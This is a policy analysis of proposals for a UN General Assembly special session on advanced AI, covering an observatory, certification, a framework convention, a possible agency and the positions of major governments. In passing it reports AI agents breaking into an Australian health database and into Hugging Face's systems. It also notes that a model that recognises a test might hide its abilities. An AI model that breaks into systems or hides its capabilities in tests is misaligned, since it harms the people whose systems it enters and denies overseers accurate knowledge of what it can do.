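The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly consists of the Assembly's former presidents. It is not an organ of the UN and can't propose a resolution, vote or call a session. In dw2's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), the futurist David Wood compares it to Britain's House of Lords, which overstates the Council's power, since the Lords can amend laws.

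In April 2025 the Council was still hoping for observer status at the Assembly. In *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*, the Slovak diplomat Galbavy (2025) sent the UN a declaration that 14 former presidents had just agreed in Bratislava. The former presidents welcomed the experts' interim report and wanted the final version to go to the Assembly's president. Their declaration supports a special session on the UN's 80th anniversary, but it was the experts who requested one on AGI.

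No UN body had endorsed the report, but NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* both presented it as a warning from the United Nations. Even Fucsko, who supports a session, writes of a "UN High-Level Expert Panel".

When the report came out, The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) said official UN briefings should follow within months. By November 2025, the organisation could cite briefings at side events and a dinner with the Assembly's president. But in March 2026, the Club of Rome's signatories were still asking the UN to distribute the report to member states, which suggests the UN had not done so.

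### Has any government asked for a session?

No government appears to have made a formal request. In May 2026 Glenn still listed such a request as a point for discussion. Even one state's request would have been hard to miss, because the UN would have had to put it to every other member. Most speakers in the Assembly's debate that September raised AI. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) describes leaders calling for oversight, audits and regulation, but not for a special session.

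The campaign has also been writing to the Assembly's president and the Secretary-General, but acting alone, neither can grant its main request, a special session. The 230 private signatures can't start the procedure, but a letter from one foreign minister could.

Some governments want part of what the experts proposed. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September and signed by 22 leaders and ministers, asks UN members to explore a new institution. It would set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. The signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission. If all 20 countries also wanted a special session, they would make up about a fifth of the 97 governments needed. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and the text does not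 define the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed that initiative. Five days earlier, on 16 September, when a reporter asked him whether the leaders' week in New York was the right occasion for a summit on AI, he replied that there was no time to prepare one, but that it "makes full sense at the right moment to have a serious international summit", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

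Guterres was not endorsing a special session. He wanted companies, scientists and civil society "on board" as well as governments, which sounds more like the existing AI summits or a world conference. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also said isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem. On 22 September he asked leaders to work towards a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) reports that his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to arrange any summit.

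### The four proposals and the Assembly's powers

The experts wanted a session to consider an observatory, a certification system, a framework convention and a study of a possible UN agency. The Assembly could start work on all four, but none would be effective without cooperation from others.

| Proposal | What the Assembly could do itself | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Observatory | Create and fund it | Information from governments and companies |
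| Certification system | Ask a UN body to develop common standards | Regulators willing to refuse uncertified systems |
| Framework convention | Open negotiations and adopt a text | Ratification by each state |
| Study of an agency | Order the study, and later create a UN programme | A treaty or similar agreements, if the agency is to inspect anything |

The Assembly can take every action in the middle column by resolution during its regular session.

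### An observatory for early warning

The observatory would track research that brings AGI closer and warn governments of security dangers. Its staff would presumably collect figures on computing power, test results and incidents, and alert governments when they saw agreed warning signs.

The Scientific Panel already does much of this. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), it may set up working groups as needed, so it could form one on AGI without a new mandate from governments. Groups outside the UN also measure AI progress. The experts' own report (The Millennium Project, 2025) cites METR, a private evaluator, on the length of tasks that AI can complete.

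The Panel is short of staff and money. Its UN support has to come from existing resources, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Governments can reconsider the Panel's terms when they review the Global Digital Compact, and giving it a permanent monitoring staff at that point would probably be quicker and cheaper than creating a second body.

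Neither an observatory nor the Panel can warn anyone about incidents it hasn't heard of. An observatory that relied on published sources would have learned of the OpenAI agent in Australia's health database no sooner than the Australian government did. It would therefore duplicate the Panel unless governments also agreed to report serious incidents within days. That duty would add something new, but governments could just as well report to the Panel.

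### Certificates for AGI

Under the second proposal, an international system would identify good practice and certify that AGI was secure and trustworthy. Glenn's summary includes checks that a system is aligned with human values, stays under control and does not deceive people. A developer would submit a model, approved testers would examine it against common standards, and regulators would keep it off the market if it failed.

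Tests can't yet support such a certificate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for treaties on advanced AI, quotes a 2024 statement by Britain's AI Security Institute that tests could not show with confidence that a system was safe. Testers cannot foresee every situation in which a model might cause harm, and small changes in a test's wording can greatly change the result.

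Scholefield and colleagues also describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability probably lacks it. He adds that a model that passes may still be harmless, since answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. But failure is reassuring only if the model was trying to pass, and a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do.

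Auditors can check a company more easily than a model. They can find out whether the company protects its model files from theft, records what its agents do and has a working procedure for shutting them down. Companies can already get certified for how they manage AI under a voluntary standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2023. Robert Trager and others have proposed certifying countries instead. An international body would judge whether a country's rules met a minimum standard, and its members would restrict trade in AI with countries whose rules did not.

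A common AI certificate that regulators everywhere accepted would be new, and it would prevent developers from avoiding strict checks by moving to the country with the weakest ones. A special session could ask for this, but the main AI-producing countries would have to give the certificate legal force. A certificate that AGI is safe would be premature, and general certificates for company management would largely duplicate existing ones.

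### A framework convention

In a framework convention, states agree on general aims and procedures and add detailed protocols later, such as the Kyoto Protocol to the 1992 climate convention. The experts wanted an AGI convention with tiers of risk. States would apply common standards and licences to some systems, develop the riskier ones in joint research facilities, and agree on red lines.

The tiers would be hard to negotiate. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start from the amount of computation used to train a model, because counting chips is easier than measuring a model's abilities. The suggested limits differ by up to a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Better training methods also let developers build an equally capable model with less computation, so any limit soon goes out of date. One proposal would have governments review the limit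 every year, and another every couple of months. Treaty amendments usually take far longer to ratify, so a convention would have to let a smaller technical body change the number.

This proposal would add the most of the four, because no UN body has a mandate to negotiate binding limits on the most capable systems. The Council of Europe's AI treaty doesn't fill that gap, because it leaves states too much discretion over private companies.

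Governments don't need a special session to start talks, however, and waiting for one might delay them. The Assembly set up the negotiating committee for the climate convention during a regular session, in December 1990. Governments adopted the text in May 1992, and it took effect in March 1994. If they began work on an AGI convention in January 2027 and kept to that pace, it would take effect around April 2030. The experts warned that AGI could arrive before then. At the pace of the cybercrime convention, governments wouldn't finish the text until about 2032.

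### A study of a UN agency

The experts first wanted a quick study of whether an agency was feasible, and they mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a possible model. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the same comparison when he launched the leaders' call, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The comparison has limits. IAEA inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are difficult to produce and impossible to copy, but a trained AI model is a set of files that a thief can duplicate. The large collections of chips used for training are a closer equivalent, since inspectors could find and count them. A useful study would have to establish what counting chips would miss, which company secrets inspectors would need to see, and who would pay the inspectors.

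Some of this work has already been done. José Jaime Villalobos, one of the nine experts, co-wrote a review of proposals for international AI institutions in 2023. The UN's own advisory body on AI considered an agency in its 2024 report but did not recommend creating one at that stage. An official study would still help establish which powers governments would let an agency have, which researchers can't find out by comparing institutional models.

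The study would be cheap and easy to commission. One idea Glenn lists for discussion in his May briefing is a UN resolution setting up a "committee of the willing" to carry it out. The study would give the leaders' call a practical next step, but it would be a modest achievement for a meeting of presidents and would not control any AI system. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in a speech to the Assembly's regular session in December 1953. The IAEA's founders then negotiated its statute, and the agency came into being in 1957.

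### What the session itself could supply

Fucsko expects a session to raise awareness among policymakers, bring different groups together and speed up agreement on common rules. The first two benefits have become less persuasive since she wrote in March 2026, because most governments have since taken part in the Global Dialogue and raised AI in the Assembly. A special session would add value mainly by making decisions that those discussions have not produced.

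A special session could produce a decision by all members on the risk of losing control of AI. The Scientific Panel is not allowed to recommend policy, and only 15 states sit on the Security Council. Members could declare, for example, that no company may release a system it cannot reliably shut down, and that governments must intervene if one does. This would go further than anything the UN has adopted on AI. But governments could easily agree to it and then ignore it, as the nuclear powers did after the 1978 disarmament session. Governments could acknowledge the risk in general terms without a special session, in the "common understandings" planned for the 2027 Dialogue.

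A negotiating mandate would add more. It would set what the talks cover, when they must finish and whether a majority can decide. An ordinary resolution could set the same terms, but a special session would have an advantage if governments used several days to settle a question that falls between the UN's civilian and military talks on AI, such as who handles an incident when nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack.

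Commitments with deadlines would probably be the most useful result of a special session. Governments could promise that by the end of 2028, any state whose companies train the most capable models will notify affected countries of a serious incident within 72 hours. The next time an AI agent broke into a foreign database, outsiders could check whether the state had kept that promise. The UN's texts on AI contain no comparable deadline. A high-level meeting could adopt the same promise, probably sooner than a special session could. The 2024 high-level meeting on drug-resistant infections adopted targets in this way.

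The reporting duty would have to differ from the one that followed the AIDS session, because almost every country had people with HIV but few have companies that train leading AI models. If all 193 governments filled in the same long questionnaire, most would have little to report beyond how they use AI and how ready they are for it. UNESCO already collects much of that information.

Short, detailed reports from the few countries with leading AI developers would be new and much more useful. Frank reports from the United States and China alone would cover most of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. Other governments could report incidents on their own territory and name a contact who can receive a warning at any hour. The Assembly can ask for all this, but it can't make the United States or China answer.

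## Could a session on advanced AI succeed, and how would it have to be designed?

Whether the United States and China would respond depends on what they want from the UN, which both governments explained in New York in September 2026.

### Who wants what from the UN

On 22 September, President Trump told the Assembly that his government "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Global Times reported. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*.

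The administration believes that the United States leads China by a wide margin and should not slow down. It also distrusts international bodies. In a 2025 plan, the White House complained that they tend to favour "burdensome regulations" and are open to growing influence from the Chinese Communist Party. It preferred to spread American technology and standards through exports, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026, Kratsios also argued that focusing on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and isolates developing countries, 24 Chasa (2026) reported.

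American officials are more open to narrow cooperation, and they evidently object much less to exchanging warnings than to a regulator. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reported that in June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but would consider coordinating with other countries on certain security threats. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that on 25 September, two days after Kratsios spoke, the White House announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents.

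China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for closer cooperation and warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and which Chinese companies often release. In 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for AI standards based on broad consensus and promised to help carry out the Global Digital Compact. A UN system probably suits China because developing countries that want cheap access to AI hold most of the votes. But supporting one doesn't commit China to letting foreigners inspect its developers.

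European governments want safeguards on AI but are selective about which UN texts they support. António Costa, the president of the European Council, has asked for international rules as ambitious as the EU's AI Act, according to a United Nations transcript. The EU's members voted against the Russian draft in November, and they also differ among themselves. France, Italy and Poland did not sign the call that Finland and Norway launched in September, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. President Emmanuel Macron wants countries to be able to audit AI models, but he also says France will compete in the race to develop them.

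For many developing countries, access to AI matters at least as much as safety. In September 2025 Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned the Security Council of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister said only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the rules they needed, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. A year later Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained that a few companies were bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. These governments could supply the votes for a session, but they would want training, computing power or money in return.

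The company leaders who briefed the Council asked for more than the US government would accept. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common ways to measure what models can do, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every state could support. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also wanted better disclosure of incidents but thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). According to The Indian Express (2026), he said his company had used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

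Nearly everyone wants some form of incident reporting. The 22 leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian call asked for shared reports, China asked for better emergency response, and the United States agreed to a channel with one other country. A session about incidents would therefore start with more support than one about a regulator or a treaty on AGI.

### If the United States stays away

The United States can refuse to take part, and meetings have a poor record when the decisive states stay out. Three governments were enough to stop the global negotiations of 1980, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons has 75 parties but has not eliminated any warheads. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so its absence would matter more than any other country's.

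But AI companies, unlike nuclear arsenals, need foreign customers. A government can keep a model out of its market until the developer meets certain conditions, even if the US government objects. The EU's AI Act already applies to American companies that sell in Europe. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) wants every country to impose such conditions at once and to license developers. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. If a special session persuaded 60 countries to set the same conditions, few developers would want to give up all those customers.

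This leverage has limits. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training and testing, so a condition that applied only when a model went on sale would not have prevented the break-in. Conditions would also have to cover how companies train and test their models, which foreign regulators can hardly check. Governments may also hesitate to exclude the best models, since their own businesses use them and the United States could retaliate with tariffs.

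American policy can change, too. The Biden administration dropped its predecessor's opposition to new IMF reserves within months of taking office in 2021. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could take up a UN text that Trump had rejected, although nobody can plan on that.

### Would consensus empty the text?

Seeking consensus has often weakened General Assembly texts. To avoid a vote, governments left the groups most at risk out of the 2001 AIDS declaration and the term "harm reduction" out of the 2016 drugs text. But they also agreed by consensus on precise rules for the disarmament bodies in 1978 and on numerical targets for drug-resistant infections in 2024. Consensus seems to most weaken passages that would require an influential state to give something up, and to weaken procedural duties much less.

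Reporting an incident costs a government little money, but it could embarrass a company or expose a trade secret. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States once rejected a way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of worries about companies' confidential information. Negotiators would probably spend more time on confidentiality than on the deadline.

A text adopted by vote may also lack the support of important states. In 2026 the Assembly's declarations on AIDS and pandemics kept passages that the United States disliked, and the United States voted against both. A duty to report AI incidents would achieve little without the United States and China, so its sponsors should seek consensus. A mandate to negotiate a treaty can pass by a majority, because states that dislike the treaty need not join it.

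### The calendar for a request in January 2027

Many people doubt that diplomats can keep up with AI. If a government asked on Monday, 4 January 2027 for a special session, its request would be one of the first letters António Guterres's successor as Secretary-General received.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | A government makes the request, and the Secretary-General asks the other members |
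| 14 January 2027 | Earliest lawful opening, if 97 members agree on the first day |
| 3 February 2027 | Last day for the 97th agreement |
| 18 February 2027 | Latest lawful opening, if the 97th agreement arrives on the last day |
| Around mid-2027 | Second Global Dialogue, in New York |
| September 2027 | Start of the Assembly's yearly session, during which governments review the Global Digital Compact |
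| About April 2028 | Realistic opening of a special session with a negotiated text |

Governments could not negotiate a serious text by February. They could open the session then, adjourn it and hold the main meeting later, as they did over COVID-19, but that would only gain them an early date. A sponsor would do better to propose a resolution that sets a later date. If the Assembly passed it at the end of March 2027 and preparations took about a year, leaders would meet around April 2028. A year is a reasonable time to prepare, since the AIDS session took at least nine months and the first disarmament session about a year and a half.

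The month of the second Dialogue is less certain than it appears in the table. In July 2026 Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, spoke of it as a year away (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The review of the Compact could fall before or after April 2028. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, describes the review as the only point at which governments can strengthen both the Panel and the Dialogue, but adds that they can propose separate resolutions on AI at any time.

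AI would change a good deal during the wait. The study that the Panel cited found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. If that continued, AI could complete tasks roughly 4 to 13 times as long in April 2028 as in January 2027. A number that diplomats chose in 2027 to define the most capable models could be useless by the time ministers adopted it.

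Governments can reduce this problem by agreeing on duties and procedures and leaving the numbers to a technical body. That body shouldn't need unanimity to make decisions. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and on technology with military uses, decide by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that other states have accused Russia of blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists.

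### Reaching companies through governments

A special session addresses governments, but companies build advanced AI. The AIDS session had a similar difficulty, because it could not set drug prices.

Treaties can apply to companies through national law. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and each member has to make sure the owners cooperate. A UN text on AI would work the same way, so its effect would depend on what each government required of its developers.

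Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments already have the laws they need. He argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European rules and laws against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right that enforcement needs no special session. But a country may not know that a foreign company's AI agent has broken into its systems, or may depend on that company for the evidence. A duty to notify would help in both cases.

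Governments also cannot leave the matter to companies that say they want rules. Oweke says technology companies have called for international action but failed to take a meaningful part in UN discussions of AI. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, distanced his company from other leaders' calls for slower development, Business Standard reported.

### Would it repeat the Panel and the Dialogue?

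A special session made up of expert briefings and speeches would duplicate the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. A session would add something only by negotiating commitments, which the Panel is not allowed to do and the first Dialogue did not attempt. Even then, it could overlap with the "common understandings" planned for the second Dialogue, so the sponsors should see what those contain before they settle the details of the session's task.

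Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told Stokel-Walker that the UN should concentrate on problems that countries cannot handle separately, such as monitoring AI incidents. A duty to share warnings passes this test, but another general assessment of AI's benefits and risks does not.

### From safety to trade and development

The two-thirds rule makes it hard to add agenda items, but delegations can bring almost any subject into the text. A session about losing control of AI could turn into an argument over monopolies, chip exports and aid. The Russian draft already combines support for the UN's role with demands for wider access. Governments could also bring in old disputes, as they did in 2020 when they fought over the list of speakers.

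Yet a session that excluded development would probably lose the votes of developing countries. Wasil and colleagues point out that security agreements often offer members something in return. The IAEA helps its members use nuclear energy peacefully, and the chemical weapons agency supports peaceful chemistry. In a text on incidents, richer countries could offer training, defensive software and money for the offices that would receive warnings. This would cost far less than building data centres.

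Larger bargains are risky, and a dispute over one is still holding up the Pandemic Agreement.

### Three ways it could end

In the best realistic case, governments would adopt a short declaration by consensus. In it, they would agree to establish the duty to warn other countries of serious incidents within 72 hours by the end of 2028, and would ask each state with leading AI developers for a yearly report. The declaration would not be legally binding. It would put pressure mainly on the United States and China.

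Each of the two governments would need a law or an order requiring its developers to report to it first. Companies such as OpenAI would have to keep good records of what their agents did, agree with regulators on which incidents were serious, and have someone on call to report them. They could go on training and releasing models as before. But a country in Australia's position would learn of a break-in within days, rather than after about three months as Australia did.

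This outcome is possible only if the United States does not object. The United States might accept a text that extends the kind of channel it agreed on with China and gives no UN body authority over companies. Given its votes on AIDS, pandemics and the Panel in 2026, that is possible but unlikely under the present administration.

A majority could also open treaty talks without the United States, but the mandate would need two-thirds of the votes cast if the Assembly treated it as a recommendation on peace and security. France has argued that AI concerns international security because it spreads expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Russian draft received 79 of 136 votes in committee and would have needed 91 under the two-thirds rule. A text from countries in several regions might win more votes, since many of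 Russia's opponents want safeguards.

If the talks began in April 2028 and kept to the pace of the climate convention, governments would adopt a treaty in September 2029, and it would take effect in July 2031. It would bind only the states that ratified it. If the United States did not ratify, the states that did would have at most 25% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If China also stayed out, they would have about 10%. The lower figure is more realistic, because China has little reason to accept limits that don't apply to its American competitors.

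Such a treaty would affect American companies mainly when they sell in member countries. They might have to submit a model to independent tests before selling it in Germany or Canada, but they could keep developing more powerful models in the United States. The treaty would be most valuable if a later American government joined.

The third possibility is a few days of speeches with no follow-up, as at the COVID-19 session. This would bind nobody, and companies would change nothing, although some might announce voluntary promises. It could do some harm, because diplomats would spend months arranging it and governments could say they had dealt with the subject. If governments called a session for February 2027, this would be the most likely result.

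### Designing a session that could work

The session's title should name something that officials can recognise when it happens. "Serious cross-border AI incidents" would be better than "AGI", because governments would argue over whether AGI existed yet, and might even argue over which term to use. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to use the term "super intelligence".

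Military systems would be harder to cover. The Assembly left them out when it launched the Global Dialogue in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, and the major powers would probably reject a duty to disclose them. But a country under attack may not know whether an AI agent belongs to a company or an army. A workable compromise would require reports on civilian systems, whoever the victim was, and let any government ask the others for information when the source of an attack was unknown.

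No existing UN body is a natural choice to prepare the text. The Second Committee deals with development and the First Committee with disarmament, and delegates to each would bring their habits from working on that subject, as the drugs commission did in 2016. A new committee in New York, open to every member, would avoid this and would suit countries with small missions. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the Panel and the Dialogue to a consensus, and a similar pair could chair the committee. The Assembly should also decide at the start what happens if consensus fails. For instance, it could let members vote after a certain date.

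Before the talks begin, the Panel could publish a short brief on how to define an incident. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, asked the Security Council for a common definition. The Panel is not allowed to recommend one, but it can compare the options. Experts from the national institutes that test AI models could then set the technical thresholds and update them by majority vote.

Developers, including companies that release open models, should attend the preparatory talks to answer questions, while governments do the drafting. A company can monitor how customers use a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody can monitor every downloaded copy of an open model. Rules that assumed such monitoring could shut out open models, which would prove Kratsios's point about established companies and alienate China. Companies harmed by AI incidents, campaigners and researchers should have the same access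 as developers, and no single government should be able to exclude them.

The session would also have to set up a body with a definite task. A small office could keep a list of national contacts, pass on warnings at any hour and publish a yearly list of the states that had reported. The cybercrime convention's 24-hour contact points are a possible model. Victims should be able to report too, since a developer's government may prefer to stay silent. For example, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on its systems, and in the AIDS reports, civil society groups described harmful laws that their governments had left out.

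If governments later gave this office the power to inspect, they would have to decide who controlled it. On the IAEA's board, 13 of the 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's member states elect the other 22 with regional balance in mind. A similar board for AI would guarantee seats for the United States and China without letting them outvote everyone else.

### Other places to start

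Most of this design would work without a special session. Governments could adopt the 72-hour duty at the high-level meeting that will review the Global Digital Compact. That review also covers internet access, data and online safety, so governments would have to divide their attention between those topics and AI incidents. A separate high-level meeting on AI incidents would avoid this problem, and the Assembly has arranged such meetings in six to nine months.

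The leading AI states could also meet without the rest. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes the G7 and Britain's presidency of the G20 will take up the subject because those groups are more focused than the UN. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN link, according to DCNews. A G20 promise could cover the United States and China sooner than an Assembly text, though countries such as Kenya and Singapore would have no vote on it.

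An agreement between Washington and Beijing is probably the best place to start. They have already agreed on a channel for incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. After the September summit, however, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would "rather not integrate" with China while it was behind. His position rules out limits on development for now but leaves room for warnings about a runaway agent. Guterres drew a comparison with the Cold War, when nuclear rivals set up ways to avoid misunderstandings, ITWeb reported.

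The Cold War also offers a precedent for two powers agreeing first and bringing in other countries afterwards. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the disarmament forum in Geneva. Other governments negotiated changes, and the Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968, during a regular session.

An arrangement between only two rivals would be fragile. Russia halted American nuclear inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the New START treaty six months later, and other countries had no say. If the United States and China can make their channel work in 2027, a special session in 2028 could be a good occasion to extend the channel's warnings to the UN's other 191 members.
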